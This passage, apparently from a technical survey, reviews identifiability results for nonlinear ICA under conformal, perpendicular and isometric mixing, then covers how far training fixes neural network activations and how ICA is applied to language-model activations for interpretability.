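A conformal map preserves angles but may change lengths, stretching all directions equally at any given point. This means that $J^\top J = \alpha(s)\,I$, where the positive number $\alpha$ can vary from point to point. The mixing of the white square meets this condition if we measure size as $q = \sqrt2\,r$, because the squared length of a step is then $4r\,(dp^2 + dq^2)$.

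Buchholz and colleagues proved that ICA with conformal mixing is identifiable. For three or more sources, they assume that the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and each has a positive, twice-differentiable density on at least some interval. The data then determine the sources up to order, signs, a shift and a shared scale.

The proof starts in the same way as for isometries. If two conformal functions $f$ and $\tilde f$ both fit the data, then $\tilde f^{-1}\circ f$ is a conformal map between flat spaces of equal dimension. Liouville showed in 1850 that there are very few such maps in three dimensions, and the result also holds in higher ones. They all have the form

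$$b + c\,\frac{A(s-a)}{\lVert s-a\rVert^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0 \text{ or } 2,$$

where $A$ is a rotation or reflection, $a$ and $b$ are fixed points and $c$ is a number. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the map only rotates or reflects, rescales and shifts. With $\varepsilon = 2$ it also includes an inversion, which takes a point at distance 2 from $a$ to distance $1/2$ before any rescaling.

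The independence of the sources rules out the inversion. Independent sources with bounded ranges fill a box with flat sides, while an inversion turns planes into spheres unless they pass through its centre. The image of the box would therefore have curved sides, and the coordinates of the image could not be independent. For sources with unbounded ranges, Buchholz and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer argument that uses the second derivatives of the log density. Only the case $\varepsilon = 0$ remains, and Comon's theorem for linear ICA determines the axes.

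The case of two sources needs a different proof because the plane has infinitely many kinds of conformal map, including maps from one rectangle onto another. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that two sources are recoverable up to a rotation if one point of the map is known. Buchholz and colleagues removed the rotation ambiguity and the need for a known point, for sources whose densities on bounded intervals stay between two positive limits. The position and size of the white square satisfy this condition because both are uniformly distributed.

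As with isometries, the theorem is most useful when the data have more dimensions than the sources. With three sources and three observed variables, Liouville's theorem allows only Möbius transformations, but there are many more conformal maps from three sources to images with thousands of pixels. A corollary allows each source to pass through its own nonlinear function before the conformal mixing, as long as the data could not also have come from a conformal mixture with two or more Gaussian sources. One can then recover the sources up to their order and a function applied to each.

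The condition still depends on how we measure angles in the data. If we gave changes along the top of the picture more weight than changes at the sides, the mixing would no longer stretch position and size equally, even though the images and their sources would be the same.

### Perpendicular influences

Gresele and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, independent mechanism analysis, which requires the columns of $J$ to be perpendicular but allows them to have different lengths, so $J^\top J$ is diagonal. Polar coordinates are an example, because a step outwards and a step around the circle are always perpendicular, but the length of the second depends on the radius.

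The motivation comes from research on causality. In a room with several speakers and microphones, each speaker's position determines how that voice affects the recordings, and we wouldn't expect the speakers to have coordinated their positions. Gresele and colleagues express this lack of fine-tuning as perpendicular columns, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular.

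They measure violations with a quantity they call the contrast. Perpendicular vectors of given lengths span the largest possible volume, so

$$c(s) = \sum_i \log\left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}\right\rVert - \log\lvert\det J\rvert$$

is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. For data with more dimensions than sources, $\tfrac12\log\det(J^\top J)$ replaces the last term. Reordering the sources, or applying a separate function to each, leaves the contrast averaged over the sources unchanged, so it ignores the differences that nonlinear ICA can't resolve anyway.

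For the white square, the columns for position and size are perpendicular, and the contrast is zero. The false solution from the Darmois construction uses the left edge and then the right edge's rank given the left. For the square with centre 0.1 and half-side 0.2, its two columns meet at about 109 degrees and the contrast is 0.06. They are not perpendicular because moving either side edge alone changes the square's size, and so also moves its top and bottom. Choosing the solution with the lower contrast therefore selects position and size.

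Gresele and colleagues proved this more generally. With equal numbers of sources and observations, a Darmois solution has a positive average contrast whenever at least two observed variables are dependent. If the true mixing is conformal, the false solutions that rotate the sources on a Gaussian scale also have a positive average contrast, except for special rotations that only exchange the non-Gaussian sources with others.

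They also trained networks to fit the data with and without a penalty on the contrast. Most networks fitted the data well in both cases, but those trained with the penalty recovered the sources better. The true mixing functions were conformal, however, so the experiment mainly tested the principle in a case where a full uniqueness theorem now exists.

For perpendicular columns in general, Buchholz and colleagues proved only local identifiability. They showed that, under mild smoothness conditions, no gradual deformation can turn a correct solution into a false one while leaving the data distribution unchanged, keeping the columns perpendicular at every stage and changing nothing near the boundary of the sources' range. Without the requirement of perpendicular columns, there are infinitely many such deformations, including a gradual twist inside a small disc.

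This result doesn't rule out a separate false solution that no gradual deformation can reach. The boundary condition is also a limitation, because it amounts to knowing the correct solution there. Buchholz and colleagues could drop this condition for one simple family, in which the mixing multiplies each source by its own randomly chosen constant and then rotates the result. They conjecture that typical cases are fully identifiable, but Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) described the general question as open in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*.

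Known exceptions include Gaussian data. Applying a separate function to each source can turn any independent sources with smooth densities into standard Gaussian variables, and the Jacobian of this mapping has perpendicular columns. Rotating the Gaussian variables keeps the columns perpendicular and leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the sources cannot be recovered uniquely. The condition must therefore exclude Gaussian data, not just Gaussian sources as in linear ICA.

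Other data with rotational symmetry cause the same problem. For points spread evenly through a ball, the distance from the centre, the latitude and the longitude are independent, and changing each one moves the point at right angles to the others. But we can place the north pole anywhere on the surface, and each choice gives different latitudes and longitudes with the same properties. Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional because they require an exact match between the mixing and the source distributions.

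Ghosh and colleagues made the argument from random directions precise. They proved that if the columns of the mixing function are random and independent of one another, the contrast is probably small when there are many more observed variables than sources. In an image of 10,000 pixels, two random directions typically lie within about one degree of perpendicular. They also cite *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) as evidence that the penalty still helps recover the sources under mild violations of the condition.

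The argument depends on the assumption that influences are random, and many real ones are not. For example, an object's size and its distance from the camera both change how large it looks, so their effects on a picture are nearly parallel. A method that requires perpendicular influences would have to replace these two factors with others. Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge that the relevance of this class to real data still needs experimental confirmation.

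### Why preserving volume is not enough

A volume-preserving map has $\lvert\det J\rvert = 1$. Buchholz and colleagues proved that this condition, which researchers had also proposed for ICA, does not by itself give uniqueness. For any source density that is twice differentiable and has a bounded gradient, a continuous family of different volume-preserving mixing functions gives the same data. This is true even if the analyst knows the source distribution. The twist is an example for standard Gaussian sources.

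They compare the classes to materials. A rigid solid can only turn and shift, while an incompressible fluid can flow in endless ways without changing the volume of any part. The number of equations that each condition imposes on $J$ at a single point reflects this difference. The table gives this number for three sources and three observations, along with the guarantees for independent sources from Horan and colleagues and Buchholz and colleagues.

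| Mixing function | Condition at each point | Equations for three sources | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | $J^\top J = I$ | 6 | Sources up to order, sign and shift, if at most one is Gaussian |
| Conformal | $J^\top J = \alpha(s)\,I$ | 5 | The same, up to one shared scale, under mild conditions on the densities |
| Perpendicular columns | $J^\top J$ diagonal | 3 | No gradual deformation away from the boundary; full uniqueness unproved, with known exceptions |
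| Volume-preserving | $\lvert\det J\rvert = 1$ | 1 | Not the sources |
| Any smooth invertible function | None | 0 | Not the sources |

### When the condition holds only approximately

No real mixing function is exactly isometric, so a theorem is useful in practice only if small violations cause small errors. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, proved that they do when the mixing is close to a local isometry. They measure the violation by $\Theta$, which combines the distances of $J$ and $J^{-1}$ from their nearest rotations over the whole range of the sources. If the mixing stretches one direction by 10% at some point and leaves the others unchanged, $J$ is at distance 0.1 from a rotation there.

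The proof has two parts. The first selects, from all the models that produce the observed data, the one whose inverse is closest to an isometry. The coordinates from this model equal

$$As + b + h(s),$$

where $A$ is a rotation and the average size of the nonlinear error $h$ is at most a constant times $\Theta$. This step relies on a theorem from the study of elastic materials. One might expect small local errors to add up, so that the map is close to one rotation in one place and to a quite different rotation elsewhere. The theorem shows that a map can't turn gradually in this way without also stretching.

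The second part applies linear ICA to data that are almost a linear mixture. A small nonlinear term shifts the directions that ICA finds by a similarly small amount. The final result is

$$\mathrm{MCC} \ge 1 - K\,\Theta^2 .$$

The square appears because correlation is insensitive to small errors. If an estimate equals the source plus an uncorrelated error with a tenth of the source's standard deviation, its correlation with the source is still about 0.995.

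The theorem shows that recovery degrades gradually, but it does not quantify the degradation for a particular data set. The constant $K$ depends on the source distributions, among other things, and if $\Theta$ is large, the bound can fall below zero and become uninformative. The sources must fill a connected region without gaps. The selection in the first part is a difficult optimization problem, and the proof assumes that the analyst knows the data distribution and the surface exactly.

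Some other uniqueness theorems, such as those for polynomial or piecewise linear mixing functions, are not robust in this sense. Functions of either kind can approximate any continuous function, including the twist, as closely as we like. Buchholz and Schölkopf built a piecewise linear mixing function that approximated a twist of Gaussian sources. In theory, the sources were identifiable up to a linear map. But when they started training a VAE at the correct solution, it moved away to a simple rotation of the data, which fitted almost equally well.

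The same problem weakens one defence of isometry. Horan and colleagues cite the Nash-Kuiper theorem, by which an isometric surface can approximate any surface to arbitrary accuracy, as a sign that the assumption is mild. But an assumption that can approximately fit any surface excludes very little when the data are noisy or finite. The approximation relies on extremely fine wrinkles, so Buchholz and Schölkopf conclude that a method for noisy or finite data would also need to penalize rapid bending, for example through higher derivatives.

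### Splitting a manifold without independence

Geometry can also separate factors without any assumption about their probabilities. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) introduced GEOMANCER, a method based on parallel transport. Parallel transport carries an arrow along a path on a surface, turning it only as much as needed to keep it tangent to the surface. On a globe, an arrow carried around a triangle with three right angles comes back turned by 90 degrees. The holonomy group at a point is the set of all such changes produced by closed paths through that point.

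Suppose each data point specifies one location on each of two globes. An arrow that points along the first globe may turn during transport, but it never starts to point along the second. The de Rham decomposition theorem gives the converse. If transport around every loop maps some smaller set of directions to itself, the manifold is a product of two manifolds, one along those directions and one perpendicular to them. The theorem requires a manifold with no missing edges, on which every loop can shrink to a point. *On the de Rham-Wu decomposition for Riemannian and Lorentzian manifolds* (2016) notes that the split may exist only locally on other manifolds.

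No algorithm can check every loop, so GEOMANCER follows a random walk over the manifold and looks for sets of directions that stay together on average. The factors it finds can have several dimensions. For example, the orientation of a three-dimensional object is a single factor, whereas ICA would look for three separate numbers.

GEOMANCER can't divide a flat factor. In flat space, every arrow carried around a loop returns unchanged, so the method has no basis for preferring one choice of axes over another. For example, it can't separate the horizontal and vertical positions of a square of fixed size. Horan and colleagues' method can separate them because its last step uses non-Gaussianity. However, GEOMANCER doesn't require the factors to be non-Gaussian or even independent.

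The method was tested on synthetic manifolds, and it needs the manifold's true metric to succeed. In a product manifold, the length of a step in one factor can't depend on the value of another. The position and size of the white square don't meet this condition when we measure lengths in pixels. Separating them this way would require a different metric, such as a pullback metric from a suitable network, and the method doesn't supply one.

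## What training fixes in a network's activations, 2020 to 2026

Researchers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), not to recover sources, and nobody can write down the mixing function that turns concepts into text. Training still restricts the model's activations, because the model computes every prediction from them. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two networks of a common type make identical predictions, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof assumes nothing about sources, independence or the geometry of the data.

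### Equal predictions and linear maps

The result covers networks that end in a softmax layer. The last hidden layer computes $m$ activations, $h(x)$, and each possible label $y$ has a learned output vector $w_y$ with $m$ entries. The network gives label $y$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_y^\top h(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{w_{y'}^\top h(x)}} .$$

Dividing the probabilities of two labels removes the sum, so

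$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = (w_y - w_{y_0})^\top h(x).$$

Suppose a second network, with activations $h'$ and output vectors $w'_y$, gives the same probabilities for every input. All its log-ratios are then the same too. Compare $m$ labels with the reference label $y_0$, and let the differences between output vectors form the rows of the matrices $W$ and $W'$. Then

$$W h(x) = W' h'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h(x) = W^{-1}W'\,h'(x).$$

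The matrix $W^{-1}W'$ is the same for every input. Both $W$ and $W'$ must be invertible. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least $m+1$ labels whose output vectors differ in $m$ independent directions.

For example, suppose two networks each have two activations and three tokens. The first network has output vectors $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so its activations are the two log-ratios. The second has $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. If an input has log-ratios of 3 and 1, the first network's activations are $(3,1)$ and the second's are $(2,1)$. For every input, the first network's activations are the sum and difference of the second's. The edges of the white square are related to its position and size in the same way.

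In a next-token predictor, $x$ is the text so far, and the output vectors come from a table with one row per token. GPT-2 easily meets the diversity condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand activations in its last layer. Image classifiers often don't meet it because they have too few labels. With ten labels and 512 activations, for example, there are only nine independent differences between output vectors, so the predictions leave the other 503 directions unconstrained.

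So if an analyst can read a concept from one network with a linear function of its last-layer activations, a linear function will also work in the other. But individual neurons and the angles between activation vectors can differ. Halving one neuron's activations and doubling the corresponding entry of every output vector changes no prediction, but it changes the cosine similarity between activation vectors, which researchers often use to compare them. The theorem establishes statistical but not structural identifiability. It also doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the nonlinear layers that follow them could undo a nonlinear change.

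Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to measure how close real networks come to this ideal. The method finds the linear combinations of two sets of activations that correlate most strongly. The mean of these correlations is 1 if one set is an invertible linear function of the other. In a simulation with two activations and 18 classes, this mean rose to its maximum during training. Networks trained to match the top of a small photograph with its bottom were more similar to each other when they were wider and trained on more data.

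They also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using the last layer and three earlier ones. The last layers correlated much more strongly with each other than the earlier layers did. This result fits the theorem but does not test it directly, because the four models have different widths and make different predictions.

### Recovering latents by classification

The same argument gives structural identifiability if the true probabilities of the labels have the softmax form. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, described a process with this property. Each class $c$ has a vector $v_c$ of length 1. The latent vector $z$ of an image in that class also has length 1, and follows the von Mises-Fisher distribution around $v_c$, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c^\top z}$. A continuous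 function that never maps two latent vectors to the same image then produces the image. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa v_c^\top z}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\kappa v_{c'}^\top z}} .$$

This is the formula for a softmax network with activations $z$ and output vectors $\kappa v_c$. A network trained to the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, reproduces these probabilities. The log-ratios between its class probabilities then equal the true ones, so if the class vectors are diverse enough, its activations are a linear function of the latents.

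Labels can reveal differences within a class because the best classifier outputs a probability for each class, not just a label. It might give one photograph of a dog a 2% probability of showing a wolf, and another only 0.1%. With enough classes, these probabilities determine the exact position of each image in the latent space. The labels need not be meaningful. Reizinger and colleagues first proved the result for a method, related to contrastive learning, that gives every training image its own label.

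In simulations with 1,000 samples, a linear fit recovered held-out latents with an $R^2$ of 99.8% when there were five latents, 100 classes and $\kappa = 10$. $R^2$ dropped to 97.2% with ten latents and 82.1% with 20. Replacing the assumed distribution with a Gaussian made almost no difference, while a Laplace distribution lowered $R^2$ to 85.4%. Raising $\kappa$ to 50, which packs each class tightly around its vector, lowered $R^2$ to 65.5%.

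In another test, networks learned to name the category of an object in synthetic images, and researchers then used linear functions to decode the object's other properties from the networks' activations. For object size in one data set, the correlation between true and decoded values was 0.99, compared with 0.21 when decoding from the pixels. On real images of a robot arm, the correlation for vertical position was only 0.71, compared with 0.44 from the pixels.

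The theorem does not fully explain these results. In dSprites, one of the data sets, objects have one of three shapes, and an object's position gives no information about its shape. The best classifier's probabilities therefore don't depend on position, and three labels fix only two directions of the last layer in any case. The network still retained position, with a correlation of 0.99, although minimizing the loss did not require it to. More likely, it retained position because that information was already in the pixels, where the correlation was 0.92, and minimizing the loss did not require removing it.

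### When predictions are only nearly equal

Real networks never make identical predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that networks with nearly identical predictions can still have dissimilar representations. It measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also the amount by which a model's expected cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value.

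Their counterexample starts with a network whose output vectors all have length $\rho$. The activations for each label form a cluster near that label's output vector. A second network is the same except that some labels have swapped positions, along with their clusters and output vectors. As $\rho$ grows, both networks become almost certain of the same label for every input, so the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The activations do not depend on $\rho$, and for some swaps no linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. In a simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

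The counterexample works because the linear proof uses the log-ratios of all labels equally, while the KL divergence gives very little weight to improbable labels. Suppose one network gives a label a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a thousand. The log-ratio of this label to the most likely one differs by about 6.9, but this difference adds at most 0.006 to the divergence.

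This is a serious problem for recovery by classification, which depends on these small probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues warn that the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues may need further assumptions before it applies to practical training. The problem may explain the poor result at $\kappa = 50$, because tightly packed classes overlap less and most labels become very improbable. Reizinger and colleagues suggest instead that the samples were too concentrated around the class vectors.

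The evidence from real images is weaker than the proof. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with only two activations in the last layer on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In one training run, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. Their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the experiment shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but not that networks with similar predictions can. The ten classes are also crowded into two dimensions, where a cluster has few possible neighbours.

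Nielsen and colleagues also defined a distance between prediction distributions that does limit how much the representations can differ. It compares log-probabilities after rescaling them by how much they vary, so improbable labels count fully. If two networks with $m$ activations are within $\epsilon$ of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations, which ranges from 0 to 1, is at most $2m\epsilon$. In the counterexample, this distance stayed near 1.32 as the KL divergence approached zero.

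The guarantee is hard to apply to large models. With 768 activations, as in the smallest GPT-2, $\epsilon$ must be below 0.00065 for the bound to be informative. Even the CIFAR-10 networks, with only two activations, were too far apart for the bound to be informative. In simulations, wider networks were closer together by this measure and had more similar representations, which agrees with the trend Roeder and colleagues found.

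### Earlier layers

Interpretability researchers often study the middle layers of a network, whose activations pass through several nonlinear layers before they affect the output. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to these layers by allowing a tolerance. In their definition, a model is $\epsilon$-nearly identifiable up to a set of transformations $\mathcal{T}$ if, for any two parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that minimize the expected loss, some $T$ in $\mathcal{T}$ satisfies

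$$\lVert h_{\theta_1} - T \circ h_{\theta_2} \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

The norm is the largest distance between the two sides over all inputs, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the ordinary definition of statistical identifiability.

Their first theorem divides a network into two parts. The lower part $h$ computes the activations of the chosen layer, and the upper part $g$ turns them into outputs. The theorem assumes that training already fixes the outputs, and that $g$ roughly preserves local distances. Specifically, for nearby activation vectors $a$ and $b$,

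$$\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert}{1+L} \;\le\; \lVert g(a)-g(b)\rVert \;\le\; (1+L)\,\lVert a-b\rVert .$$

Two training runs then have the same activations up to a rotation or reflection, a shift, and an error of at most

$$\epsilon = c_D\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2L+L^2},$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ are constants that do not depend on $L$.

The reasoning resembles the argument for local isometries. Since the two runs have the same outputs, $g(h(x)) = g'(h'(x))$, so applying $g'$ and then the inverse of $g$ takes the second run's activations to the first's. Each step stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, and the two together by at most $(1+L)^2$. If $L$ is small, this map nearly preserves distances and must be close to a rigid motion. The last-layer theorem determines activations only up to an invertible linear map, but here the limit on distortion also rules out strong stretching.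 We can then use linear ICA to look for the remaining rotation.

The error falls slowly as the distortion decreases. The square root is 0.46 for a distortion of 10% ($L = 0.1$) and 0.14 for a distortion of 1%, so halving the error requires reducing the distortion to about a quarter of its value.

The condition on $g$ is also hard to satisfy. If the activations vary along a direction that doesn't affect the output, $g$ maps different activations to the same output, and no finite $L$ satisfies the inequality. A classifier with ten outputs can't preserve distances in a layer whose activations vary in hundreds of independent directions. The condition is more plausible for an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input from the activations. A language model's vocabulary is large enough to avoid the problem of too few outputs, but some directions may still have no effect on the output.

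Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. They point to earlier research in which common training techniques kept networks' stretching factors close to 1. They also leave finite data and imperfect training for later research. The tolerance $\epsilon$ doesn't cover either, because the definition compares only networks that have reached the exact minimum.

### More latents than neurons

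A network may have too few neurons for all the latents that affect its task. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, studied what happens in this case. They assume that the labels depend on the latents through $p(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^* z)$, and define the effective number of latents, $n'$, as the number of independent directions in latent space that affect the probabilities. (This is the rank of $W^*$ after subtracting the average row.)

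If the last layer has $m \ge n'$ neurons, every network with the lowest possible loss has activations of the form

$$h = Az + \nu(z).$$

The term $\nu(z)$ lies in directions that do not affect the network's output, so it can be any function of the latents. The same comparison of log-ratios as before shows that the rest is linear.

If $m < n'$, the best activations are generally a nonlinear function of the latents. Suppose instead that the best encoder were linear, $h = Az$. With too few neurons, some change in the latents would alter the true probabilities but not the activations. The network could adjust its activations separately for each input, so at the optimum no such adjustment can reduce the loss. Zhou and Klindt show that a linear encoder can meet this condition only if all the output vectors are equal. But a network with equal output vectors gives every label the same probability,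 and another linear network has a lower loss, so the encoder was not optimal.

A test of the threshold used eight effective latents, 64 labels and between two and ten neurons. With fewer than eight neurons, a nonlinear encoder always had a lower KL divergence from the true probabilities than a linear one. With eight or more, both divergences were close to zero.

Nobody knows which side of this threshold a language model falls on. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it could have tens of thousands of effective latents, far more than the number of neurons in its last layer. In that case, two copies that make the same predictions would still have linearly related last layers, but neither layer would be a linear function of the latents. Representations can therefore agree across training runs and still distort the latents nonlinearly.

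### From linear mixtures to single latents

Even when recovery is linear, each neuron may respond to a mixture of latents. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which the individual latents can be recovered.

The first set applies when the label comes before the latents, as when someone chooses a digit and then writes it. The latents are non-negative, and within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions. The network has as many neurons as latents, and its activations can't be negative. Among all networks with the lowest loss and a fixed amount of variation within classes, the one with the smallest average squared activation, which represents energy use, has neurons that each respond to exactly one latent.

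Since $h = Az$ is non-negative for every non-negative $z$, no entry of $A$ can be negative. A neuron that mixes two latents therefore incurs an extra penalty from their product, which nothing can cancel. Suppose two latents each have mean 1 and variance 1 in some class. A neuron that equals the first latent has an average squared activation of 2. An equal mixture with the same variance, $0.71z_1 + 0.71z_2$, has an average squared activation of 3. The network with the lowest penalty therefore has no neurons that mix latents.

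In simulations with five latents, networks recovered the latents almost perfectly up to a linear map, but separating them took much longer. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, only three of ten runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million training steps. With a weight decay of 0.03, all ten did. Zhou and Klindt then varied the assumptions one at a time, starting from this setting:

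| Setting | MCC |
|---|---|
| All assumptions met | 0.99 |
| Latents correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.97 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.97 |
| Log-normal latents | 0.67 |
| Signs of 10% of latent values flipped | 0.77 |
| Signs of half the latent values flipped | 0.05 |
| No weight decay | 0.83 |

The theorem requires non-negative activations, but training with weight decay separated the latents almost as well without this constraint. It mattered far more that the latents themselves were non-negative. This limits the result, because many natural quantities, such as left-right position, have no obvious lower limit at zero.

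The second set of conditions applies when the latents generate the data and someone then labels it, as with photographs. There can be more latents than neurons, as long as there are enough neurons for the directions that affect the labels. At most $k$ latents are nonzero at once. The labels depend on the latents $z$ only through $A^*z$, where the matrix $A^*$ has fewer rows than columns. Zhou and Klindt assume that $A^*v = 0$ has no nonzero solution $v$ with $2k$ or fewer nonzero entries.

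Training then gives a matrix $A$ for which $Av = 0$ has the same solutions. If two latent vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries produced the same activations, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and would satisfy $Av = 0$, so it must be zero. In the earlier example with columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the observation $(2,2)$ could have come from $(0,0,2)$ or $(2,2,0)$, but only $(0,0,2)$ is possible if at most one source is active at a time. Compressed sensing uses this principle to recover sparse signals from fewer measurements than unknowns.

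Zhou and Klindt present this as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But the theorem shows only that the latents are unique once we know $A$, and training an SAE requires learning $A$ too. In their simulation with 16 latents and eight neurons, a method with access to either the true latents during fitting or the learned matrix recovered the latents almost perfectly when one, two or three were active. Dictionary learning, which had only the activations, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active latent and did notably worse with more.

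### Matching neurons across networks and monkeys

If different networks isolate the same latents, a neuron that responds selectively in one should have a counterpart in another. Zhou and Klindt used an automated interpretability score to measure how selectively each neuron responds, then found its strongest correlation with any neuron in a second network. Among four image networks, more interpretable neurons had stronger correlations in all 12 comparisons. The pattern was weaker among three small language models.

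They ran the same test on recordings from two macaques that viewed 3,200 images. The neurons were in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. The correlation between interpretability and match quality was 0.158 for the 110 neurons of one animal ($p = 0.099$) and 0.135 for the 58 neurons of the other ($p = 0.31$). Neither correlation is statistically significant, so the data are compatible with no relationship, and interpretability would explain less than 3% of the variation in match quality.

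The results for artificial networks are stronger, but any theory in which networks learn some common features and some arbitrary mixtures would predict the same pattern. In the brain recordings, noise alone could produce the pattern, since a noisy neuron would have a low interpretability score and poor matches.

### Perfect training and true latents

These uniqueness theorems describe networks that have reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. Real training sets usually have only one label per image and one continuation per long passage of text. On such data, a flexible network can keep reducing its loss by assigning more probability to the observed label or continuation, so the lowest training loss no longer corresponds to the true probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can come arbitrarily close to zero loss on such data while their activations are far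 from linearly related.

The simulations gave better results than this worst case. Reizinger and colleagues recovered five latents almost perfectly from 1,000 samples, and several studies found that larger networks agree more closely. Ordinary training therefore seems to favour the linear solution in simple settings, although these theorems don't explain why.

The assumption that true latents exist is different in kind, because it can be met by definition. For any task where every label has nonzero probability, we could define the latents as the log-probabilities of the labels, plus whatever else is needed to determine the input. The equation $p(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^*z)$ then holds automatically, and linear recovery follows from the form of the output layer. The result is informative only if we have some independent reason to care about the latents.

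These quantities must also affect the log-ratios linearly. Suppose people label white squares "large" or "small", and the log-ratio of the two labels increases linearly with the square's area. Predicting these labels gives the best network a linear direction for area but not for side length. Zhou and Klindt say that the largest gap in their theory is whether a true sparse process exists, and that this may be a philosophical question.

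Researchers can still check whether activations contain particular concepts. Reizinger and colleagues did this for two networks that classify real photographs, using yes-or-no human annotations such as whether an object looked darker than usual. Linear classifiers predicted most of the annotations significantly better than chance from the networks' activations. But linear classifiers could also predict some of the annotations, including brightness, from the raw pixels or from an untrained network's activations. The researchers note that the annotated properties are probably not the true latents.

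## Independent component analysis of trained networks' activations, 2023 to 2026

If training fixes a layer's activations only up to a linear map, linear ICA is the natural tool for choosing the axes. It had some early success with word embeddings, which represent each word by the same vector in every context. Yamagiwa and colleagues (2023), for example, reported interpretable components. Results on activations that depend on context were weaker. Huben and colleagues (2024) used ICA as a baseline in work that helped establish sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as an interpretability tool. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), early studies applying ICA to such activations found no gain in interpretability over SAEs.

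In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) attribute this poor result partly to the software. The earlier comparison used a standard version of FastICA, which often fails on language model activations. They built a more reliable version and examined the components it found in detail.

An ICA study of a network's activations can support three claims about a component: that its scores are far from Gaussian, that people can tell what it responds to, and that it is one of the independent sources that generated the data. Comon's theorem concerns the third claim, which does not follow from the first two. In language models, researchers have tested only the first two.

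### Making FastICA work on language models

Liu and Han studied three small models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They analysed the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. For each layer, they collected one million of these vectors from random positions in a public text dataset.

FastICA normally finishes when every component's direction has stopped changing, apart from its sign. In language models, a few tokens have far longer activation vectors than the rest, which disturbs the fit. A few components also keep oscillating after the others have settled. Liu and Han therefore changed the procedure:

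1. Divide each activation vector by its length before centring and whitening. They call this row normalization.
2. If some components never settle, accept the layer anyway once 95% of them have, and mark the rest as unstable.
3. If this also fails, halve the number of components and start again, stopping at 16.

With one million vectors per layer, ordinary FastICA converged for 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Normalization raised this to 8, and the 95% rule raised it to 10.

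Settling is a weak test, however. With only 1,000 vectors per layer, FastICA with normalization settled on nine layers, one more than it did with a million under the same strict rule. But 1,000 samples are far too few to estimate 768 directions. When a space has almost as many dimensions as samples, a single sample usually stands out from all the others in some direction, which makes that direction look highly non-Gaussian. Accepting a layer therefore means only that the calculation finished, and another million vectors might still give different components.

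### Non-Gaussian directions

Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of activations along random directions, directions from published SAE dictionaries, and directions found by ICA. In all three models, activations were close to Gaussian along the random directions, had higher kurtosis along the SAE directions, and had the highest kurtosis along the ICA directions.

The result for ICA mainly confirms that the algorithm works, since FastICA searches for such directions. The result for SAEs is more informative because nobody trained them to maximize kurtosis. A likely reason is that both methods find features that are rarely active. If a feature is simply on or off, and is on for a share $p$ of all tokens, its excess kurtosis is

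$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6 .$$

A feature that is on for one token in 300 has an excess kurtosis of 295, while a feature that is on half the time has one of −2. One of the GPT-2 components, which responds to the word "after", has an excess kurtosis of 298.

Liu and Han also measured how much text it takes to activate a component strongly. For each component, they took the examples with the strongest scores, usually about 20. They gave the model only the last token of each example, then the last two, and so on up to 11, stopping when the component was again among the 15 strongest at that token, with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis generally needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. The most non-Gaussian components are therefore often detectors for single words or short phrases. A component for a broad theme can have much lower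 kurtosis, such as 5.4 for a Gemma component that responds to cryptography and computer security.

Most components in early layers depended only on the token itself or a few tokens before it. Later layers had more components that depended on context, although those that required the most text were often in the middle layers.

### What people can read from the components

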